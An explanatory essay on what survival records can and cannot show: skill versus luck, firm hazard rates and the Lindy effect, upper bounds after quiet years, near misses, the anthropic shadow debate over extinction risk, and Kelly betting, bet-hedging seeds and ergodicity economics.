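Knowing how a record was produced helps in judging whether it reflects skill. In the game, only seven of the players whose rounds were fresh contests won all ten, and six of those seven were skilled. But a perfect score was a poor sign of skill because the observer could not tell these seven from the 1,100 players who had only repeated their first win.

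The order of successes and failures can also be informative. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) imagine equal numbers of high- and low-quality people who each make two attempts. High-quality people succeed on the first attempt 60 per cent of the time and low-quality people 40 per cent. After a success, their chances of succeeding again rise to 70 and 59.5 per cent. Someone who succeeds twice then has a 64 per cent chance of being high quality. If high-quality people succeed 50 per cent of the time after a failure and low-quality people 5 per cent, someone who fails and then succeeds has an 87 per cent chance of being high quality. That chance falls to 53 per cent if low-quality people recover 30 per cent of the time, so recovering from failure is strong evidence of high quality only when few low-quality people can do it.

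Their evidence includes Canadian ice hockey players who reached the National Hockey League. Players the junior league had initially passed over scored more points and earned more than those it had selected. As with the scientists who missed a grant, this does not show that rejection helps, because the comparison leaves out players who never reached the league. Denrell and his co-authors found a similar pattern in the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song. Among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality. Greater effort after a bad start does not explain this result, because the songs themselves did not change.

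For companies, yearly changes in position may be more revealing than the number of years in the lead. If a company's position follows a random walk, one lucky year can keep it ahead for a decade, but each year's change is new evidence. Applying the usual test to these changes can show whether the company tends to improve its position, but not whether it deserved its original lead. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes a 1991 study by Daniel Levinthal that separated companies' tendency to improve from the variability of their fortunes. He found that companies differed in both, but mainly in variability.

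Skill gets harder to detect as a field improves. When each round of selection removes the weakest, those who remain are more skilled but also more alike, so luck accounts for more of the differences in their results. By the formula, if selection halves a typical manager's edge over the others while luck stays as variable as before, detecting that edge takes four times as many years.

Years matter in the formula only because each one adds a new result, and some kinds of work produce results much faster. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time about questions with even odds needs about 400 independent forecasts to reach a score of 2. At two forecasts every working day, that takes less than a year, while an investor with the same accuracy who makes one large bet on the market each year would need about 400 years.

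## Does having survived so far mean that the danger is small?

A firm's long life can be evidence that it is unlikely to fail soon. The strength of that evidence depends on how much firms differ in their risk of failure. Suppose that 1,000 firms start in the same year. Half are sturdy, with a constant hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next year, given survival until now) of 2 per cent. The other half are frail, with a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent.

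| Age | Sturdy firms left | Frail firms left | Sturdy share | Average hazard rate | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 6.0% | 30 years |
| 10 | 409 | 174 | 70% | 4.4% | 38 years |
| 20 | 334 | 61 | 85% | 3.2% | 44 years |
| 40 | 223 | 7 | 97% | 2.3% | 49 years |

The average hazard rate almost halves in 20 years because the frail firms drop out faster. No firm has become safer. Someone who knows only that a firm is 20 years old should put its chance of failing next year at about 3.2 per cent. But someone who has seen the accounts and knows that the firm is frail should still put the chance at 10 per cent, whatever the firm's age.

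If all firms share one hazard rate, a firm's age is no evidence of how safe it is. This seems to have been roughly true of the bomber crews Dyson studied, since experienced crews were lost as often as new ones. Age is also no evidence of safety if nothing could have failed. If a government had rescued every failing firm for 20 years, all 1,000 would have reached that age, and half would still be frail.

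The average hazard rate can fall even when each firm becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Suppose that every firm's hazard rate rises by half at the age of 20, to 3 per cent for the sturdy and 15 per cent for the frail. The survivors' average is then about 4.8 per cent, still below the 6 per cent for new firms, though every survivor is in more danger than it was at the start.

### The Lindy effect

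The growth in average remaining life in the table is a mild form of the Lindy effect, Taleb's favourite example of survival as a test. In his 2012 book *Antifragile*, Taleb wrote that things that show the effect are "aging" in reverse, and he treated each extra year of survival as a sign of robustness. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) showed that the effect can arise even if things don't become more robust with age, either because they differ in how fragile they are or because we don't know how fragile a particular thing is.

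Ord's main example is something with a constant hazard rate k that we do not know. Suppose that any value of k between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely. For a known k, the chance of lasting beyond time t is e⁻ᵏᵗ, and averaging this over the possible values gives

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk=\frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt}\approx\frac{1}{Kt}$$

once t is large. The chance of lasting to 2t is then about half the chance of lasting to t, so something that has reached age t has an even chance of doubling it. A radioactive atom of an unknown isotope would behave this way. The atom does not change while we wait, but the longer it lasts, the less likely it is to be one of the short-lived kinds.

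People also state the effect in two ways that cannot both be true. If the median remaining life always equals the present age, something 10 years old has a one in three chance of reaching 30 and a one in ten chance of reaching 100. These chances fall so slowly that the average remaining life is infinite. If instead the average remaining life always equals the present age, the chance of reaching 100 is only one in a hundred. Taleb officially claims only that life expectancy rises with age.

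Ord found that the effect still appears when the hazard rate rises as a power of age, provided we are uncertain enough about the rate's scale. It disappears when the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. It also fades if the hazard rate cannot be close to zero. No firm in the table has a rate below 2 per cent a year, so average remaining life can never exceed 50 years, even for a firm that has lasted 200 years.

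The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar rule by assuming that we meet a thing at a random moment in its life. That moment has a 95 per cent chance of falling in the middle 95 per cent of the thing's life, in which case the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott tried this on 44 Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their predicted ranges.

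*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that such wide ranges are too easy to satisfy. For the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, Gott's range ran from about 3 to 4,800 more years. The same rule implied a one in five chance that *Nature* would last at least another 492 years, which is a strong claim to make from its age alone. Ord adds that if we guessed, in each year of every person's life, that they would live as long again, we would guess too low exactly as often as too high. But we would also be predicting another five years for a child of five and another ninety for a woman of ninety.

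### Do old companies die less often?

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 public companies in North America between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within ten years, a hazard rate of around 7 per cent a year. The paper found that a company's chance of disappearing hardly depended on its age, whatever its line of business. If that is right, a public company that has lasted 40 years is about as likely to disappear next year as one that has lasted five.

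The first estimate of the companies' half-life was only seven years, because it counted only companies that had both appeared and disappeared during the period. This is the reverse of the usual survivorship bias, because it left out the survivors. Including them raised the estimate to between 10 and 12 years.

Most of these disappearances were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8 per cent. Daepp and colleagues report that the rate was roughly constant both for mergers and for going out of business.

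Other researchers have found that young firms die more often than older ones, a pattern that sociologists call the liability of newness. Daepp and colleagues cite studies that found it among American manufacturing plants and Argentinian and Irish newspapers. But a study of West German businesses found that firms were fairly safe just after their founding, probably because they were still spending their starting capital, and became more vulnerable later.

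These findings can be reconciled because Daepp and colleagues counted a company's years from when it first reported sales in their database, often long after its founding. Many weak firms never reach that point. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the average hazard rate falls by nearly 3 percentage points in the first 20 years and by less than 1 point in the next 20, so an observer who arrived in year 20 would see only the smaller fall. Newly listed companies have also just raised money, which may protect them for a while.

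A constant overall rate also doesn't prove that all public companies are equally sturdy. The frail ones may drop out while the rest grow more rigid or out of date. If every firm's hazard rate in the example had nearly doubled at age 20, the average would have returned to 6 per cent, and someone comparing new firms with 20-year-old ones would have concluded that age made no difference.

The data show signs of such a mixture. One of the curves that Daepp and colleagues fitted levels off, with 7.5 per cent of companies never disappearing. Taken literally, the curve implies a hazard rate of 6.8 per cent at first, 5.5 per cent after 20 years and 2.9 per cent after 40. This evidence is weak, because the levelling off partly reflects companies that were still alive when the data ended. The database also records very few exits before 1975, which creates survivorship bias in that period.

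Very old companies are better evidence. Daepp and colleagues calculated that with a constant hazard rate of about 10 per cent a year, 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, and the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 until its liquidation in 2006. If only one company in 1,000 had a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, about 13,500 out of 100 million would reach 200. A small share of companies with a low hazard rate can therefore make up nearly all of the oldest firms while hardly changing the average hazard rate for all companies.

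Higher death rates among young firms could also mean that firms learn and become safer as they age. Records of when firms died cannot show whether firms learn or the frail ones just die first. The difference matters when deciding whether to keep a struggling young firm alive. If firms learn, a few years of support might make it safer, but if the frail ones just die first, it will be as frail when the support ends. Either way, a firm's age does not show that its practices are good in other ways, since a firm can have a low risk of dying and still earn poor returns.

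### Sixty quiet years

Some dangers have never struck at all. Suppose that a town has stood below a dam for 60 years and the dam has never burst. The observed frequency is zero, but nobody would conclude that the dam cannot burst. If the chance is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a run of luck this long would happen only one time in 20:

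$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 60 years without a burst, the limit is about 5 per cent a year. At that rate the dam would more likely than not burst within the next 14 years. The same limit applies to an investor who has 60 years of prices from one stock market that never closed.

A best guess, unlike the limit, requires some idea of how likely the various hazard rates were before the quiet years began. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all of them as equally likely, and showed in 1814 that the chance of a first failure after n successes is then 1/(n + 2). This gives 1.6 per cent for the dam, which is probably still far too high. Laplace's assumption makes a dam with a 90 per cent chance of bursting each year as likely as one with a 1 per cent chance. Engineers know that dams are safer than that, and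 most of what the town knows about its safety comes from the engineering.

Quiet years alone can hardly ever show that a rare disaster is rare enough. The town would need about 3,000 quiet years to lower the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 a year. It could instead use ten years of records from 300 similar dams, including any that burst, if the dams share the same hazard rate and fail independently.

### Near misses

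Suppose that floodwater reached the top of the dam three times in those 60 years, and the dam held each time. Residents could reasonably see these floods as successful tests or as warnings, because the yearly danger is the chance of such a flood multiplied by the chance that the dam then gives way. The three floods are evidence that such floods are common, and the dam's survival is some evidence that it is strong.

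Laplace's method can weigh the two. With no floods in 60 years, the estimated chance of a flood is 1/62 a year. The estimated chance that the dam would fail in a flood stays at 1/2, since nothing has tested it, so the yearly danger is 0.8 per cent. With three floods, the estimated chance of a flood rises to 4/62 a year, while the chance that the dam would fail in one drops to 1/5, so the yearly danger is 1.3 per cent. The three narrow escapes therefore make the dam look more dangerous than a record with no floods would. But if the town already knew how often floods came, each escape could only lower the estimated danger.

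Three escapes are also a very small sample. They are compatible with a chance as high as 63 per cent that the dam fails in the next flood, by the exact formula for the upper limit.

Business researchers define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that managers fail to learn from near misses because they judge them as successes and so feel safer. They distinguished this felt risk from the risk calculated from the statistics. In their second experiment, they gave all participants data on past failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses, to see how it affected their decisions.

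Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk the next time. Feeling safer after a near miss is a mistake when the odds are already well established. If good data put the chance of failure at 40 per cent, there is still a 22 per cent chance of escaping three times in a row, so three escapes are little reason to revise the figure. When the odds are very uncertain, feeling somewhat safer can be reasonable, as in the example of the dam.

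### When failure would have removed the observer

The town can learn from dams that burst elsewhere. But nobody could find an eruption in Earth's past that had ended all life, because nobody would be there to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic shadow* that the historical record therefore makes such catastrophes look rarer than they are. They call the histories that no one could observe the anthropic shadow.

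Ćirković and colleagues used a simple model to illustrate the problem. Suppose that each period has a one in two chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that life has a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption. Then 50 per cent of periods have no eruption, 5 per cent have one that life survives and 45 per cent have one that ends it. Observers can look back only on periods that life survived, so they would expect to find an eruption in 5 out of every 55, or one in 11. The true rate is 5.5 times as high. If no eruption is survivable, they will find none, whatever the true rate. For events that would certainly end humanity, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

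Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that observers need to know what rate is likely, given what they have seen. The factor of 5.5 instead describes what survivors will probably see if the true rate is one half. Suppose observers look back on 11 periods, find one eruption, and are deciding between a rate of one half and a rate of one in 11.

| | Rate of 1 in 2 | Rate of 1 in 11 | Rate favoured by the evidence |
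|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

Together, life's survival through 11 periods and the single eruption favour the observed frequency, exactly as one head in 11 tosses of a biased coin would. The comparison in the second row supports the anthropic shadow when taken alone, because among survivors a single eruption is more likely if the true rate is high, but life would hardly ever have lasted 11 periods at that rate. The deadliness of eruptions makes no difference, because the chance of surviving a single eruption is one tenth under either rate and so cancels.

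Thomas illustrates the point with people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on the diet, the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100 is hardly evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence. The difference is whether the people were chosen because they had survived, and the dispute about the anthropic shadow is about whether our own record of survival is more like the first sample or the second.

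Thomas argues that we are like the second by imagining Jill, who studies Earth's history from Mars, where there are no eruptions. Her existence does not depend on life surviving on Earth, so she can estimate the eruption rate from the observed frequency. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change anyone's estimate.

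This step is the most open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists. One view, the self-sampling assumption, is that people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever exists. The online essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies this to the Cold War. It starts with even odds between a high risk that gave humanity a 1 per cent chance of surviving and a low risk that gave it a 90 per cent chance. Even on the self-sampling assumption, survival favours the low risk by 90 to 1, so the probability of the high risk falls to 1.1 per cent.

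That result assumes a single planet. Suppose instead that there are a great many planets like ours, and that each one that survives the danger has as many people after it as before it. About 1 per cent of all people would live after the danger if the risk is high, and about 47 per cent if it is low. Finding yourself alive afterwards then favours the low risk by 48 to 1, instead of 90 to 1. So on this view there can be a shadow, though here it removes only part of the evidence.

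Thomas avoids the problem by rejecting its starting point. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) defends a version of the principle that people should usually match their beliefs to the known chances. Thomas thinks it would be odd if ordinary reasoning about a coin depended on how many people might exist as a result of the toss. The example of Jill will not convince a reader who prefers the self-sampling assumption, since that assumption can lead Jill, too, to different conclusions about the chances.

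### How long humans have lasted

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long our species has survived to estimate limits on its yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be one in ten if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, and only about one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the record of the whole genus *Homo*, about 2 million years, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

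They worried that part of this record might have been inevitable. Humans can estimate their extinction rate only once they can do things like date fossils, a stage the paper calls observerhood. If reaching that stage takes a long time, any species that makes the estimate will find a long record of survival. They therefore took it as given that humans reached observerhood, and asked how much more they could learn from the record's length.

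In the simplest model, a species has the same chance of developing into observers at any time. Correcting for survivorship bias then makes only a small difference, raising the limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000. If extinction were very likely, the few species that became observers before dying out would have done so unusually early and would look back on a short past. Our long past is therefore still evidence that extinction is not very likely.

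The result is different if observerhood always takes a fixed time τ. What the record then reveals about μ depends on

$$e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$$

If τ is also 200,000 years, this equals 1 for every μ, and the record is no evidence at all. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought it implausible that reaching observerhood takes a fixed time. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argued that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also allow for some luck in reaching observerhood early. They noted that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

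Thomas disagrees with them about what to take as given. Reaching observerhood required surviving until then, so he counts that survival as evidence too. Let F(t) be the chance that a species has become an observer by time t if it is still alive. The evidence is that humans have lasted t years and are observers now, and its probability is

$$F(t)\times e^{-\mu t}$$

F(t) does not depend on the extinction rate μ, so it gives no evidence for one rate over another. The full 200,000 years still count as evidence, even if observers take a fixed time to appear, and the limit stays at 1 in 87,000.

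Ćirković and colleagues think the record can be badly misleading, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it needs a correction, though probably a small one, and Thomas thinks it needs none. For natural extinction, choosing between Thomas's view and that of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues changes the limit by less than a factor of two, unless the time needed for observers to emerge was nearly fixed. Thomas's case seems stronger if you are willing to start from the chances of what happens on one particular planet.

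Other evidence depends much less on our survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their limits fit the extinction rates of other mammals, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The most severe volcanic eruption of the past 2 million years happened about 74,000 years ago. If humans had survived it only by extraordinary luck, we might expect other great apes to have suffered badly, but most show no sign of a population crash at that time.

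None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from dangers that our ancestors did not face. The world has had at least two nuclear powers since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war put the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of one at about 4 per cent a year. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, those odds made the risk of extinction that year more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes.

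## When is avoiding ruin the right first aim?

A 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster can easily go sixty years without producing one, but it adds up over a lifetime. Someone who takes this risk every year for 50 years survives with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. The risk may look acceptable each year, yet about two in five people who take it for 50 years will not survive.

A limit on the risk of each decision is therefore a poor safeguard. Someone who takes ten 1 per cent risks of ruin a year has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. The limit has to cover the whole plan. To keep the chance of ruin over 50 years below 5 per cent, the total yearly risk must stay below about 0.1 per cent.

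Repeated risks do not always add up to certain ruin, though. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, about 86 per cent of those who run it survive for good. A growing cushion can have the same effect. Love Your Work describes a professional poker player who averages $100 an hour but has long losing stretches, so the career depends on a bankroll large enough to outlast them. Suppose that the hourly results have a standard deviation of $1,000. If the player never raises the stakes or spends the winnings, the chance of ever going broke is roughly

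$$e^{-2\mu B/\sigma^2}$$

where B is the bankroll, μ the average hourly gain and σ the standard deviation. With $5,000 the chance is 37 per cent. With $20,000 it is under 2 per cent, however many hours the player puts in.

### How much to stake on a good bet

Avoiding ruin doesn't have to mean refusing risk. The more lucrative of the two bold policies among the thousand firms is like a bet that either triples the stake or loses it, at even odds. A player who stakes everything on that bet ten times in a row multiplies their money by about 58 on average. But only one player in 1,024 wins all ten rounds and ends up with 59,049 times the original sum, while the rest lose everything.

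Suppose instead that the player stakes a constant share f of their money each round and leaves the rest idle. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run about half the rounds are wins, so wealth typically grows each round by the factor

$$G(f)=\sqrt{(1+2f)(1-f)}=\sqrt{1+f-2f^2}$$

The expression under the root is largest where its derivative, 1 − 4f, equals zero, so the best share is a quarter. The typical growth factor is then √1.125 a round, which is growth of about 6 per cent.

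John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule in 1956. If a bet pays b times the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the share that maximises long-run growth is

$$f^*=p-\frac{1-p}{b}$$

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives the fraction to stake as the edge divided by the odds. Here the edge is an average profit of 50 cents per dollar staked and the odds are 2 to 1, so the fraction is again a quarter.

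The table shows what happens to $100 at other stakes. Half of all players do at least as well as the typical figure.

| Share staked each round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 20 rounds | Average wealth after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | $216 | $265 |
| 25% | 6.1% | $325 | $1,055 |
| 40% | 3.9% | $216 | $3,834 |
| 50% | 0% | $100 | $8,674 |
| 75% | −20.9% | $0.91 | $58,352 |
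| 100% | −100% | $0 | $332,526 |

A larger stake always raises average wealth, but typical wealth is highest when the player stakes a quarter of their money each round. A player who stakes more than half usually loses money over a series of favourable bets. Staking 75 per cent never loses everything in a single round, but after 40 rounds $100 has typically shrunk to less than a cent. So a rule that forbade only total losses would still allow stakes that are nearly as ruinous. A player whose only aim is to survive stakes nothing, so their wealth never grows.

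In practice, players have good reasons to stake less than Kelly's share. First, the odds may be worse than the player thinks. If the true chance of winning is 40 per cent, the bet is still favourable on average, but staking a quarter loses about 1 per cent a round, while staking an eighth gains about 1 per cent. Second, the player's money can fall sharply even when they have the odds right. A player who stakes a quarter has about a 43 per cent chance of seeing their starting sum halved at some point. Staking an eighth cuts that to about 11 per cent and keeps three-quarters of the growth.

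Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent on the stake, run 1,000 times from a starting sum of 1,000. With Kelly stakes, the median final sum was 17,269, and the money grew more than a hundredfold in 166 runs. But 130 runs ended with no gain, and the worst ended with 18. With half the Kelly stake, the median was 8,043, only 46 runs ended with no gain, and the worst ended with 145.

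### Sixty-one players and a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people find a sensible stake on their own. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them in bold type that it would come up heads 60 per cent of the time. Most of the players were economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side and keep what they had at the end, up to $250. They learned of this cap only when they placed a bet that would reach it if they won. Kelly's formula gives a stake of 20 per cent of the balance on heads, which is $5 on the first flip.

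Haghani and Dewey found that 28 per cent of the players went bust, which they defined as finishing with less than $2, and only 21 per cent reached the cap, or finished with at least $200. In simulations, players who staked a constant share of their money between 10 and 20 per cent reached the cap about 95 per cent of the time. At 5 or 40 per cent, the success rate fell to about 70 per cent, presumably because players who bet too little often run out of time to reach the cap, while larger bets can use up a player's money.

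The players' average stake was 15 per cent, which would have worked well if they had bet it consistently. But they swung between tiny bets and huge ones. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, and quite a few thought it best to bet more after a loss. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Three-quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards said they had believed the coin favoured heads. The players who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so after a string of heads, as if tails were due.

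The comparison with 95 per cent is somewhat harsh on the players. They could have made about 300 flips in the half hour but averaged 119, partly because those who went bust or reached the cap stopped early. Over 119 flips, a constant stake of 20 per cent reaches the cap about two times in three, still three times the players' success rate.

Staking everything was a poor choice even for someone who cared only about the average payout, although a player might reasonably gamble with a gift as small as $25. Turning $25 into $200 by staking everything takes three wins in a row. The chance of that is 22 per cent, almost exactly the share of players who succeeded. The average payout was $91, whereas a steady bettor could have expected nearly $240. Players who went bust lost their stake, but they lost more by being unable to bet on the remaining flips.

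### Seeds that wait

A similar trade-off applies to annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. Their seeds can sprout in the next growing season or lie dormant in the soil, and if they all sprout before a drought, the plant's line ends. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely, that a sprouted seed leaves three seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and that dormant seeds always survive. This is the tripling bet with seeds in place of money. If every seed sprouts, the number of seeds grows by 50 per cent a year on average, but the first bad year kills them all. If only a quarter sprout, average growth drops to 12.5 per cent a year, but the population typically grows by 6 per cent a year.

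Biologists call this bet-hedging, a strategy that makes reproductive success less variable but lowers its average. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes delayed germination as the classic example.

The theory predicts that species whose success varies more from year to year should hold back more of their seed from germinating. Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* reports a test of this using long-term records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, including 21 years of data on reproduction. Rainfall drove most of the variation in success, and some species were much more sensitive to it than others. The sensitive species had lower germination rates. This is a correlation between species, so some other trait of the sensitive plants could be responsible, but it is consistent with delayed germination protecting against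 drought.

Unlike idle money in the betting game, seeds left in the soil can die. If a tenth of the dormant seeds die each year, the best share to sprout in the example rises to 29 per cent, and even then the population shrinks by nearly 2 per cent a year. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, describes a study with similar results by William Cuello and colleagues, who used 30 years of data on ten Sonoran species to model how the plants would cope with scarcer and less reliable rain. Better survival of dormant seeds was the trait that most often helped. A fall in average rainfall did more harm than a fall in its reliability, and a species that could switch at once to its ideal germination pattern gained only a little. Hedging protects against variation but can do little about conditions that are worse every year.

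The strategy with the highest long-run growth does not always have the best chance of survival. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* finds that survival also depends on how much growth varies. A small population can die out in a few bad years even if its long-run growth rate is high, just as a Kelly bettor can be down to a few cents with excellent bets still to come.

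### One life or many

People disagree about whether everyone should maximise long-run growth. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann argue that everyone should, using the example of a less generous coin. Heads raises a player's wealth by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a single player typically loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is more than 130 times the starting sum, but the typical player has about half of 1 per cent of that sum and only 14 per cent of players are ahead.

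Peters and Gell-Mann call an observable ergodic if its expected value stays the same over time and one person's average over a long enough period converges to it. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, but its growth rate is, so they propose that a rational person maximises the growth rate. This means choosing the bet with the highest expected gain if gains and losses add up, or the highest expected logarithm of wealth if they multiply. They grant that an average over many people can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, but they set that case aside because decision theory concerns individuals.

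Taleb makes the same distinction with a casino. If a hundred people gamble for a day each and the 28th goes broke, the 29th is unaffected. But one person who gambles for a hundred days and goes broke on day 28 cannot play on day 29. Peters has since developed the idea into a programme called ergodicity economics. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the textbook he published with Alexander Adamou in June 2025 begins with the same coin.

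Economists usually tell people to maximise expected utility rather than average wealth. This means giving each outcome a number for how much one values it, weighting those numbers by their probabilities and choosing the option with the highest total. Paul Samuelson used this theory to attack the growth rule decades before Peters took it up. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) objected to the belief that, over enough rounds, maximising growth comes close to maximising anyone's expected utility.

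The tripling bet shows why he was right about that. The best stake depends on how a person values wealth w.

| Utility of wealth | Best share to stake | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | −100% |
| √w | 50% | 0% |
| log w | 25% | 6.1% |
| −1/w | 12% | 4.5% |

None of these shares changes with the number of rounds. With the utility −1/w, for example, expected utility after n rounds is

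$$-\frac{1}{W_0}\left(E\left[\frac{1}{r}\right]\right)^n$$

where W₀ is the starting sum and r is the factor by which one round multiplies wealth. Whatever stake makes the bracket smallest is best for one round and for a thousand. At Kelly's stake of a quarter, r is 1.5 or 0.75, and the average of 1/r is exactly 1. A person with this utility would therefore see a thousand rounds of Kelly betting as no better than leaving the money in a drawer, although they would almost certainly finish vastly richer. The small chance of finishing very poor matters that much to them. One may find this timid, but it is a preference, and no theorem about the long run makes it a mistake. According to Ziemba, Samuelson seemed to think that this utility, which leads to about half the Kelly stake, fitted the data better than the logarithm did.

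*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows that long-run results can also take a very long time to appear in risky ventures. In the tripling bet, a Kelly bettor needs about 94 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of being ahead of where they started, and nearly 390 for the same chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much. An investor who makes one such decision a year will not live long enough to reach either number.

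Peters charged that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity, as if people could collect the average of what happens to their copies in parallel worlds. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that the theory doesn't need this assumption. It ranks a person's options, even for a choice made only once, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average.

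They also give an example in which the growth rule leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. In the first, each round divides their wealth by 1,000, so they end with a thousandth of a cent. In the second, each round multiplies their wealth by ten, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The second process gives them a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million, yet the first has the higher average growth rate, because the rare loss is so large on a logarithmic scale. Peters could fairly object that three rounds are not a long run. But people do face choices with few rounds, and the example counts equally against treating ruin as infinitely bad.

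Expected utility can handle ruin without treating it as infinitely bad. Give ruin a utility of 0 and carrying on as now a utility of 1. A policy that brings a chance p of ruin and otherwise a life valued at v is then worth choosing if

$$(1-p)\,v>1$$

For a 1 per cent risk taken once, v need only be slightly above 1.01. For the same risk taken every year for 50 years, v must exceed 1.65, so the theory accounts for accumulating risk as long as one applies it to the whole plan. If ruin instead has a utility of minus infinity, as zero wealth does under logarithmic utility, even a tiny chance of ruin is unacceptable. But then a 1 per cent risk and a one in a trillion risk are equally bad, so the theory cannot help anyone choose between them.

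Other economists doubt that ergodicity adds anything. Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, argues that Peters's average curve rises while his single player's curve falls because the first is the logarithm of an average and the second is a path of typical outcomes, which has nothing to do with ergodicity. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) objects that Peters never defines the economic problem he is solving, and interprets his advice as simply to maximise growth, which Kelly's followers had been recommending for half a century.

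Peters's supporters also appeal to how people behave. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, known as the Copenhagen experiment, found that participants chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and became nearly indifferent to risk when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Doctor and colleagues objected to an early version because only ten of the 312 rounds in each treatment, picked at random, counted towards the payout. Participants could hardly work out what their choices implied, and this was harder still when gambles multiplied their wealth, which could have made them more cautious.

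In *The Brussels experiment*, Vanhoyweghen describes a simpler test. Economics students chose between pairs of fifty-fifty gambles with the same expected value, one more variable than the other. When the gambles multiplied wealth, students under time pressure preferred the safer gamble, which has the higher growth rate, while those with unlimited time were close to indifferent. When the gambles only added or subtracted money, the two groups behaved alike. Time pressure therefore does not seem to have made students more cautious in general, though it may have made them wary of gambles that were harder to assess. Neither experiment can show how much growth a person ought to want.

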